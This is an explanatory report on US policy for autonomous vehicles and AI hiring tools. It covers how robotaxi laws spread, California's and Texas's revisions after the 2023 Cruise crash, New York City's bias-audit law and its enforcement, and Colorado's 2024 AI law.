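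NHTSA adopted the levels in 2016. The next year, Eno urged states to use them too, so that a developer would not have to check 50 different definitions. Arizona's 2018 order used them, defining a fully autonomous vehicle as one with a system designed to work at Level 4 or 5. That wording would have weakened Uber's argument, because a car designed to drive itself counts even while a test driver is watching it. California's wording left room to argue that the watching took the car outside the law. Companies still have some control over how the law treats them, because the classification depends on what they say they are building.

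States don't always mean the same thing by the same terms. Buckley and colleagues found that some states treat Levels 3 to 5 as fully automated and others only Levels 4 and 5, so a Level 3 car can fall under the special rules in one state but not in another. Georgia uses some of SAE's terms without defining the levels in its code, and Eno criticised the state's 2017 definition for being unclear about cars that still need supervision. States that legislated more recently tend to follow SAE and the 2019 uniform act more closely.

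The shared vocabulary is also weak evidence that states copied one another. An engineers' association wrote it, the federal agency NHTSA endorsed it, and think tanks and companies recommended it, so two legislatures could both use "minimal risk condition" without reading each other's bills. States could ignore NHTSA's advice without penalty, so it wasn't coercion.

### What was there to learn from?

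A Penn State study, *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024), tested whether learning was the main reason states adopted these laws. It combined interviews with an analysis of pairs of states, and looked for signs of both learning and competition in the early adoptions. It found substantial evidence that states learned from one another, with help from intergovernmental organisations and private companies.

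The interviews make this more convincing than the dyadic data alone. There is also documentary evidence of how the laws spread. Gibson's report for Kentucky reprinted Arizona's 2015 order, a model state policy and a draft bill that Bryant Walker Smith had written in 2014, so Kentucky officials had these texts well before their state allowed deployment. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run the agencies that license drivers, is another common source for states. Its guidelines recommend SAE's terms, a lead agency and permits for both testing and deployment, though many states have not closely followed the advice on permits.

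It is harder to see how states could have learned whether the laws *worked*. When Nevada, Florida and California legislated, nobody was running a robotaxi service, and the same was true during the rush of 2017. Legislators had test mileage, and a short calculation shows how little it could tell them about safety. More than 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015, in about 3.1 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.13 deaths for every 100 million miles. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of getting through m miles without one is:

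P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

Ordinary human drivers would have a 99.7% chance of driving 300,000 miles without a death, the distance Google's cars had covered by September 2012. They would have a 98.9% chance over the million miles that Gibson reported in 2017. The cars would have to drive roughly 265 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as average drivers. The test cars also usually had a person ready to take over, so their record reflected both the software and the person.

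Injuries are more frequent, so they would have been slightly more informative. At 2015 rates, human drivers would injure about 0.8 people per million miles. But no amount of testing with a human at the wheel could show how an empty car behaves when a firefighter waves it away from a hose.

So states were probably learning about other things, such as how a DMV runs a permit scheme, which definitions cause arguments and whether companies turn up after a law passes. But in 2015 Bryant Walker Smith said it was "not clear" that passing a law had led to more testing anywhere. Uber's move a year later showed that enforcing a strict law could drive testing away, but not that passing a law attracts it.

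In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) focus more on what companies do when every state has its own rules. Learning and complying with each set of rules is expensive, and investors worry about whether a young firm can expand. The differences also give companies leverage, because they can start in a state with favourable rules and then press others to follow, and states that want their business may offer better terms. Google's path from Nevada to California fits this well, although California's law was stricter than Nevada's.

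The two studies are compatible, because the company that tells a legislature what another state has done is often the one threatening to go there. That makes learning and competition very hard to separate in this field, and it means legislators often got their information about other states from a company with a stake in the decision. Better evidence would have had to come from the states themselves, and how much they produced depended on whose rules they followed. California's permits required companies to report crashes and when a test driver took over. Arizona's rules produced far fewer public records, yet most of the states that opened their roads to driverless cars chose rules closer to Arizona's.

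## Were the first robotaxi laws corrected once robotaxis were in service?

Once driverless cars began carrying passengers, gaps in the early laws caused problems. Police who saw a robotaxi run a red light had nobody to ticket. Some states had no permit they could revoke if a company's cars proved dangerous. Fire crews had no standard way to move a car that had stopped in front of them. In most states, companies reported little about crashes or breakdowns.

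California and Texas started from very different laws. Both now have robotaxis in service, and both have rewritten their rules since 2024.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024).

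Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the company's video ended at the first stop and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

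On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, effective immediately. The agency's reasons, given in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a driver in the car.

California already had the power to suspend an operator because its law lets the DMV write rules for doing so. Texas did not, because its 2017 law required no permit that could be suspended and barred both state agencies and cities from adding rules. General Motors and Waymo testified for that law, and the state Senate passed it 31 to 0, according to the House Research Organization's *SB 2205* (2017).

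### A ticket with no fine

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill (AB) 1777 in September 2024, almost a year after the crash. *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (California Legislature, 2024) lets a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), who wrote the bill, said that with enough of these reports the DMV could track safety and adjust permits.

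A notice under the act carries no fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. The Judicial Council of California (2024), which makes policy for the state's courts, had warned in early August that traffic penalties suit individuals, not companies, and that courts might take action over a missed hearing before the manufacturer had received the ticket. The enacted version keeps these cases out of traffic court, possibly because of these concerns.

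Critics quoted by Land Line, a truckers' magazine, objected that the act does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice, or to one that fails to pass it on. The second omission is more worrying given what happened with Cruise, because the DMV again depends on a company to report unfavorable information about itself.

A 2017 Texas law had already made the owner of the driving system responsible for traffic violations. The state's 2025 law directs police to cite the company that holds the state's authorisation. Texas's lighter early law was the better one on this point, and California did not copy it.

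### Moving a stopped car

Since 1 July 2026, AB 1777 has also required companies with driverless cars on the road to staff a phone line and answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Each car must have a two-way voice link to a remote operator, who can immobilise the car, move it as directed or let an official move it. Officials can also send a message marking out an emergency area, and within two minutes the company must tell its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

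None of this helps much if the car won't respond to the remote operator. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, an article for the League of California Cities, pointed out that companies had no duty to send anybody to the scene. Senate Bill (SB) 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, creates that duty from July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text:

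- A company must immediately dispatch a technician when one of its cars blocks traffic or emergency access, or when an emergency official asks for one. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation.
- A company can owe up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.
- City attorneys and county counsel bring these cases, and their governments keep the money.

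The 30 minutes start when the technician is requested, which may be well after the car stops. Suppose a robotaxi blocks a fire station's driveway at 2:00, and the crew spends ten minutes talking to the remote operator before asking for a technician. The larger penalty cannot apply until 2:40. The smaller one could apply earlier if the company knew about the blockage and sent nobody.

The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. It first required technicians to arrive within 10 minutes. Amendments changed this to 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The final act sets no time limit and requires the DMV to write guidelines by July 2028. The bill also required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, then one for every five, but the final act sets no ratio.

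Some of this weakening looks reasonable. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from a libertarian think tank, had objected that a 10-minute rule ignored geography and traffic, and the DMV must now consider both. Other changes left the act's findings broader than its binding section. The findings state that anyone giving remote input to a moving car must be in the United States, to avoid communication delays, but the binding section covers only remote drivers, who steer and brake, and not the remote assistants who advise a car when it is stuck.

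The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the service workers' union SEIU California as the sponsor of SB 1246, with support from other labour groups, consumer organisations and associations of first responders. Companies that make or run autonomous vehicles opposed it. Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, spoke of cars that block fire trucks or become "stranded during a system-wide failure" in a release from his office, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*.

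Cities had complained about robotaxis for years. In 2023 San Francisco asked the state's utilities commission, which separately licenses robotaxi passenger services, to impose safety requirements before letting the services expand. The commission allowed the expansion, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the city's call to reverse it. After months of headlines about robotaxis impeding first responders, San Diego's council called for more safeguards on 14 September 2026 (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*), when SB 1246 was already on the governor's desk.

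### Better records in California

California had required companies to report crashes and each time a test driver took over, but the second measure is useless for a car with no driver. In April 2026, after three rounds of public comment, the state's DMV finished new rules that replace much of this system. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the new data companies must report, including system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Companies must also report miles travelled, which are needed to calculate crash rates.

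The rules also changed how a company gets a permit. It must now submit a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV will evaluate its substance. A car must first complete 50,000 test miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one.

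The mileage requirement by itself is weak evidence of safety, because at the 2015 injury rate ordinary drivers would have about a 92% chance of covering 100,000 miles without hurting anyone. The DMV will therefore have to rely mainly on the safety case, which it will judge against a standard of "unreasonable risk" that the rules do not define.

The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather. An agency that can restrict a service without shutting it down may be willing to act sooner.

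### Texas adds an authorisation

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires a company to get state authorisation before it carries goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. Enforcement began on 28 May 2026. The company must state in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, come to a safe stop after a failure and meet a few other conditions. If the paperwork is complete, the Department of Motor Vehicles must grant the authorisation, which has no fee and does not expire. Operating without one is a crime, and each day is a separate offence.

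A company must also file a plan that tells emergency crews how to contact its staff and how to tow the car. *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Texas Department of Public Safety, 2026) lists 18 plans from 16 companies. Texas does not set a deadline for companies to answer a fire crew's call or require them to send a technician.

The state can now suspend a company, but slowly. It may act on safety grounds only if a vehicle is unsafe and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. A robotaxi that merely holds up a fire engine may not qualify. The process then has several steps:

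1. The department sends a notice and gives the company a "reasonable period" to fix the problem.
2. If the company certifies that it has fixed the problem, the suspension does not go ahead.
3. If it does not, the department issues a decision, and the company has 10 days to ask for a review.
4. The department has another 10 days to complete the review, and only then does the suspension take effect.
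5. The company can ask for a hearing. If the state does not hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the authorisation automatically returns.

If the department allowed two weeks for repairs and both sides took all the time allowed, a suspension would begin on about day 34. California suspended Cruise on the day it notified the company. Texas can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its documents, but not for injuring someone.

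The 2025 law kept the ban on city rules, and Austin Monitor, a local news site, told readers not to expect any from Austin. The law replaced the old bar on state agency rules with a narrower one against rules that discriminate against automated vehicles. Robotaxis must now carry the insurance that Texas requires for ride-hailing drivers, an improvement on the minimum for an ordinary car. But the law also exempts ride-hailing companies that use automated vehicles from the state's accessibility pilot, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). This exemption arguably creates a new gap for disabled passengers.

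| Gap | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Ticketing a car with no driver | Notice to the company since July 2026; no fine in AB 1777 | Owner of the driving system answerable since 2017; ticket now goes to the authorised company |
| Suspending an operator | Immediate suspension possible before the Cruise crash; narrower restrictions added in 2026 | Nothing to suspend before the 2025 law; now possible after notice, time for repairs and any review |
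| Moving a stopped car | Phone and voice links since July 2026; technicians and local penalties from July 2028 | A plan on file with the state; no response time |
| Crash and breakdown data | Crashes, failures, immobilisations and mileage; response records from 2028 | The collision duties of any driver; no regular company reports in the 2025 law |
| City powers | Can sue over obstruction from July 2028 | State ban on city rules kept |

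### What prompted the repairs, and did anyone copy them?

The Cruise crash was probably one reason for California's changes, but the people behind them mostly gave other reasons. Ting had ridden in a driverless car and found it safe, and he wanted California to act before such cars became common. SB 1246 came from unions, cities and emergency crews dealing with obstruction, and it passed almost three years after the crash.

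What prompted Texas to act is harder to identify. The official statement of SB 2807's purpose concerns trucking companies that want to give safety equipment to independent contractors without turning them into employees, and it does not mention robotaxis. Another bill, SB 2425, contained the same definition of an authorisation holder, so legislators seem to have joined two proposals. According to Governing, researchers at Texas A&M University had warned that the 2017 law left questions open about data, privacy and whether the cars could follow rules written for people. But the state acted only when commercial service was growing in Austin.

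There is little sign that either state copied the other's corrections. Texas passed its law nine months after California's AB 1777 but did not adopt the 30-second phone line or the two-minute emergency zones. Its authorisation is closer to Arizona's 2018 order, which also relied on a company's written statement. However, Texas and California both call their emergency documents "First Responder Interaction Plans". Texas may have taken the name from California officials, or from companies that had already written such plans for them.

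California and Texas now both define automated vehicles by SAE's levels, which should prevent another dispute like Uber's in 2016, but their definitions still differ. California's includes Level 3 cars and follows any later revision of the standard. Texas limits the term "automated motor vehicle" to Levels 4 and 5 and refers to the April 2021 edition, so its legislature may have to amend the law if SAE changes the levels.

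Of the early adopters, Georgia seems to have come closest to leaving its law alone, since the main terms from 2017 still apply. Buckley and colleagues list Atlanta and Las Vegas among the cities where automated services now run, but Nevada's major rewrite in 2017 came before any robotaxi service opened. So the arrival of robotaxis does not automatically lead a state to revise its law.

### Driverless trucks

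Until April 2026, California prohibited driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. Trucking companies saw this ban as the flaw in the state's rules, and the DMV's new rules removed it. Developers of these heavier vehicles must complete 500,000 test miles with a driver and 500,000 without one, ten times the requirement for cars. Kodiak, a driverless truck developer, welcomed the clarity of the new rules, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Teamsters California, which represents truck drivers, sued the DMV over the rules in August, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, by the reporter Austin Jenkins.

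The industry argues that driverless trucks will save lives and ease a driver shortage, while opponents fear accidents and lost jobs. The early laws for driverless cars did not settle this dispute, partly because truck drivers do more than drive. Kentucky legalised driverless vehicles in 2024, and critics objected, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers, that a human must sometimes change a truck's axle configuration when it crosses a state line.

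The rules on emergency access are also less settled for trucks. AB 1777 exempts heavy commercial trucks from its requirements for a voice link in the vehicle and access to any manual override, though the DMV can write separate ones for them. SB 1246 kept that exemption, but its requirement to send a technician covers trucks too.

### Did light early rules do any harm?

Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers, its cars have 90% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death and 81% fewer that cause any injury. If those figures are right, a state that delayed robotaxis to perfect its rules would have left people riding with more dangerous drivers. Tom Fisher, an architecture professor at the University of Minnesota, told ASCE that overregulating a safe technology "doesn't make a lot of sense".

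The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less, but weaker evidence about the effect of the laws. Waymo runs cars under both strict and light rules, and its caution may be partly due to California's testing requirements, in which case Texas benefits from rules it never adopted. A permit system does not prevent every serious failure, since a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian under California's stricter rules, but it did let the state take Cruise's cars off the road.

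Crash rates also miss cars that block an ambulance without hitting anything, which is the problem most of California's recent changes address. California's 2026 rules will begin to give the state usable counts of stuck cars. In Texas, the state Senate is studying how SB 2807 has worked. The Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026) urged legislators in August to gather evidence first, since the programme was only three months old. That is sensible, but the law doesn't require companies to report most of what legislators would need. The Texas DMV has opened a public complaint form but says it is unlikely to act on anything short of serious bodily injury (*Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). Texas also gets some data from the crash reports that federal rules require companies to send to NHTSA, but those reports need not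 include a ten-minute delay to a fire crew.

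## What happened to New York City's AI hiring law, and who copied it?

Illinois regulated AI in job interviews in 2019, two years before New York City passed its hiring law. Some employers had begun asking applicants to record video answers for software to score. The law firm Gordon Feinblatt's *Employment Law Update* cites a Washington Post count of more than 100 employers using AI-driven systems, which had analysed the facial movements, word choice and other traits of more than a million job seekers.

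Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* requires employers to tell applicants before the interview that AI may analyse it, explain how the software works, and get their consent. Employers may share the video only as needed to evaluate the applicant, and must delete it within 30 days if the applicant asks, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The act did not require bias testing of the software. In 2021 Illinois added a duty to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state, but only for employers that rely solely on the software to choose who gets an in-person interview. An employer can avoid that duty by giving a recruiter some say in the choice.

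Maryland's narrower 2020 law bars employers from using facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note*, 2020). The bill passed the Senate 45 to 0 and became law that May without the governor's signature (Maryland General Assembly, 2020). Gordon Feinblatt describes it as a response to AI-driven hiring assessments, but it covers only technology that recognises or tracks individuals. It does not cover software that scores an applicant's choice of words, and it probably does not cover software that reads facial expressions without identifying anyone.

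The Illinois and Maryland laws did not spread far. When New York's council acted in November 2021, Gajda (2021) described the city as "joining Illinois and Maryland". A few months into enforcement in 2023, the law firm Epstein Becker Green still called the city's law one of the few to regulate AI in employment. The city does not seem to have copied either state's text, since Illinois and Maryland relied on the applicant's consent and New York required an audit.

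### From the seller to the employer

Laurie Cumbo, the council's majority leader, was the lead sponsor of the New York bill, which dates from 27 February 2020, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021). The first version would have banned sellers from selling a hiring tool that had not had a bias audit in the previous year, and required them to include a yearly audit at no extra cost, according to CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus and background-check companies. Maurer (2020), in *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*, also described the audit as the vendor's job.

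Civil rights groups found the bill's main weakness that November. Cahn (2020), who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), pointed out that a company whose audit revealed bias could go on selling its product. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) opposed the bill because it would "give cover to vendors" of discriminatory systems. In a joint letter (S.T.O.P., 2020), civil rights and labour groups asked the council to make employers and vendors fix the disparities they measured and consider less discriminatory alternatives.

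The council did not add that duty. It did move responsibility from the seller to the employer. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer or employment agency may use an automated employment decision tool only if it meets three conditions:

1. An independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year.
2. The employer has posted a summary of the results on its website.
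3. The employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones $500 to $1,500, with each day of use counting separately.

Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that a city can regulate employers on its territory much more easily than software companies based elsewhere. But employers and their auditors usually can't examine a vendor's model or its training data.

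The council passed the bill on 10 November 2021. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law in December. It required an audit of automated hiring tools but attached no consequence to a bad result. An Associated Press report by O'Brien (2021), *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, described a much stronger law, one that banned the tools unless a yearly audit could show that they would not discriminate.

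### Which tools count

The law covers a tool only if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to decide what "substantially assist" meant. It published a draft rule in September 2022, revised it in December and issued the final version in April 2023. The law had nominally taken effect that January, but the department did not start enforcing it until 5 July, as CIO Dive reported.

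Under the final rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

The law covers an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and the interview and work history 30% each, but not one that weights all three equally, even if it uses the same software on the same applicants. Recruiters probably seldom write down such weights, so an employer has a lot of freedom in describing how it decides, and outsiders can't check the description.

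The first draft's third test was broader because it covered using the output to "overrule or modify" a conclusion. If a recruiter ranks a candidate fifth and the software's score moves her down to fifteenth, the score has modified the recruiter's conclusion, but an employer could argue that it has not overruled it.

NYSSCPA (2024), the state's society of accountants, repeated a Wall Street Journal account in which the rule originally covered most automated hiring tools and the final version limited the scope. The published drafts suggest a smaller change, since the September 2022 version already contained all three tests. Most of the narrowing happened when the department first put the council's phrase into a rule, and the deletion of "or modify" took it a step further. Some of the department's other changes made the rule stricter or more accurate:

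| | First draft, September 2022 | Final rule, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How the employer uses the output | Relies on it alone, gives it most weight, or uses it to "overrule or modify" | Relies on it alone, gives it most weight, or uses it to "overrule" |
| Software covered | Only if cross-validation, or training and testing data, refine its inputs and parameters | Condition dropped, so more software qualifies |
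| Who may audit | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool | Also excludes anyone who works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either |
| Comparing scores | Each group's average score | Share of each group scoring above the median |
| Small groups | Included | Auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data |

The change to medians corrected an error. If men average 80 on a test and women average 70, the ratio is 0.88. Adding 100 points to every score would raise the ratio to 0.94 without changing anybody's rank or the share of each group that scores above the median.

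DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), narrows the law's reach further by excluding software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The statute says the notice must allow applicants to request an alternative selection process, but the rule adds that employers need not provide one.

### What the audit calculates

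Suppose an employer's tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women.

1. The selection rate for men is 60 / 200 = 30%.
2. The selection rate for women is 36 / 150 = 24%.
3. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so 24 / 30 = 0.80.

The auditor does the same for each race and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate.

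Federal agencies have long used a rough guideline, known as the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination that deserves a closer look. In the example, selecting one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.78. With groups of this size, a ratio below 0.80 is weak evidence of discrimination by itself, because even if the tool treated men and women identically, a gap of at least six percentage points would occur by chance about one time in five.

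Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, whether 0.80 or any other figure. According to DCWP's FAQ, the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit shows. The rule includes a hypothetical audit of a "culture fit" score in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints.

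A good ratio can also hide disparities when employers that share an audit use the tool for different kinds of jobs. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for office jobs, and 20 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs. Women's ratio for office jobs is 0.75, and men's ratio for warehouse jobs is 0.67. When the jobs are pooled, the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, so the published ratio is 1.00. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reported a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

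The exemption for small groups has a similar effect. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, the auditor may leave out a group of 199 people, even though that is enough people to estimate a selection rate reasonably well.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested the law by having 155 Cornell students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for what it requires them to publish. The students searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers in case the students had missed something.

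The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found only 14 reports and 12 notices.

An employer without a report may be ignoring the law, but it may also use no such tool or have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and another said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after somebody applies.

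The reports that did appear were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools fall below that line, and some said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could be used as evidence in a discrimination suit, while breaking Local Law 144 costs at most $1,500 a day per violation. About a fifth of the ratios were missing because of the 2% exemption, and most of those concerned Indigenous groups.

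Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) later tried to collect every public audit under the law and found 116 between July 2023 and early November 2024. They reported that the audits were hard to find and read because the city keeps no central collection.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

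DCWP had checked 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Some companies may account for more than one potential violation. The comparison shows that the city overlooked faults in published audits, but it doesn't cover employers that published none.

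The Comptroller's staff also posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's helpline, to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

The department relied mainly on such complaints to find violations. This would have been a poor method even with a working phone line, since few applicants know enough to complain. As recently as June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the de Blasio administration had given it no new resources to enforce the law.

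In its reply to the Comptroller, the city disputed that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, and help from the city's technology office in reviewing audits. It declined to study why so few people complained, to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff found.

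DCWP turned down the recommendations most likely to reach employers that publish nothing. It probably has the power to pursue those employers. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely did it.

### Has anything changed in 2026?

The law and the rule appear unchanged since 2023. In the summer of 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed the 2021 law and the rule that took effect in July 2023. The department could restore "or modify", or write a broader definition, through an ordinary rulemaking without waiting for the council. So the difficulty of changing the law only partly explains why the definition has survived. Neglect and the agency's lack of expertise explain more. Employers also benefit from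 the definition and have no reason to ask for a different one.

Enforcement is more likely to change. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP early in the year, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money, staff and technical capacity. In November the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), named algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The department's other priorities include pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how many of its new staff will work on hiring. The newspaper The Chief, in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), also described a shift from warnings to a more concrete strategy for regulating how AI affects workers.

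Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so it depended on employers fearing that a bad audit result would lead to a discrimination case. A federal case now looks less likely, though private and state cases are still possible. The audit measures disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Burrows (2026) wrote in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking that part of civil rights law. She used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces it.

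### The copies

Legislators in New Jersey and New York State wrote bills that borrowed the city law's terms and audit requirement, but neither state had enacted one by the end of 2025.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill 4909, from December 2022, would have banned the sale of an "automated employment decision tool" unless it had passed through a bias audit in the past year and came with a yearly audit at no extra cost. These are the terms of New York City's first bill, which the city council had dropped more than a year earlier. Either the New Jersey sponsors used the abandoned draft as their template, or both bills came from the same outside source.

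State Senate Bill 7623 followed the enacted version of the city's law. It was introduced in August 2023, a month after the city began enforcing that law. The bill would have barred employers from using an AI hiring tool without a bias audit in the past year, published results and notice to candidates. It would also have limited electronic monitoring.

Both bills therefore appeared before anyone could know whether the audits worked, though their sponsors may have learned from New York's drafting or admired the city for being the first to act. The New York City Public Advocate, a city watchdog, found in the September 2026 report *Artificially Inevitable* that enacted AI laws around the country remained limited in number and reach despite the many bills introduced.

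Other states had reason to be wary from early 2024. Wright and colleagues' results were in the news that January, and in February Maurer (2024) published *New York City AI Law Is a Bust* on the website of the country's main association of human resources managers. Later that year Illinois passed a law without New York's audit requirement. It prohibits employers from using AI in hiring in ways that result in discrimination, whether intentional or not, and requires them to tell applicants and employees when they use it, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Colorado's 2024 law also differed from New York's in design, and covered many kinds of automated decision besides hiring.

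The dates are consistent with lawmakers having learned from New York's failure, but they do not prove it. Illinois already had a human rights act that it could extend to AI, and it might have done so even if New York's law had worked.

Party politics does little to explain why the bills stalled in New Jersey and New York State, because Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in each state while the bills were pending. Opposition from employers or vendors could have stopped them in either state. The federal attack on disparate impact came too late to explain why they stalled before 2025, though it may discourage new bills.

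The explanation with the most direct support is that lawmakers preferred another model, since Illinois enacted one. Its law bans the discriminatory result itself, which answers the objection Cahn raised in 2020. But an Illinois applicant who suspects bias gets a notice and no figures, and will find it hard to show that the software treated one group worse than another.

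## Why was Colorado's AI law replaced before it took effect?

Colorado's 2024 law covered many more decisions than New York City's, which regulated one use of AI and did not require employers to act on a bad audit. Colorado required companies to prevent discrimination as well as look for it. The legislature postponed the law once, then replaced it in May 2026, about seven weeks before companies would have had to comply.

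### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning any that made a consequential decision about a person or were a substantial factor in one. It covered hiring and seven other areas, including lending, housing, insurance and health care. It required the companies that make these systems (developers) and those that use them (deployers) to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". That term included unlawful differences in impact, so a company could break the law without intending to discriminate.

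An employer that used résumé-scoring software would have had to:

1. run a programme for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination, in line with a recognised standard;
2. assess the software's impact at the start, every year and within 90 days of a substantial change;
3. tell applicants about the software before the decision;
4. give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a person;
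5. report to the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the software had discriminated.

An employer with fewer than 50 staff could skip the first two steps if it met certain conditions, such as not training the software on its own data. A company that met every requirement was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

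Colorado's assessments would have come with a duty to act, which New York's public audits lack. But applicants would rarely have seen an assessment, because the law exempted the copies sent to the attorney general from open records requests.

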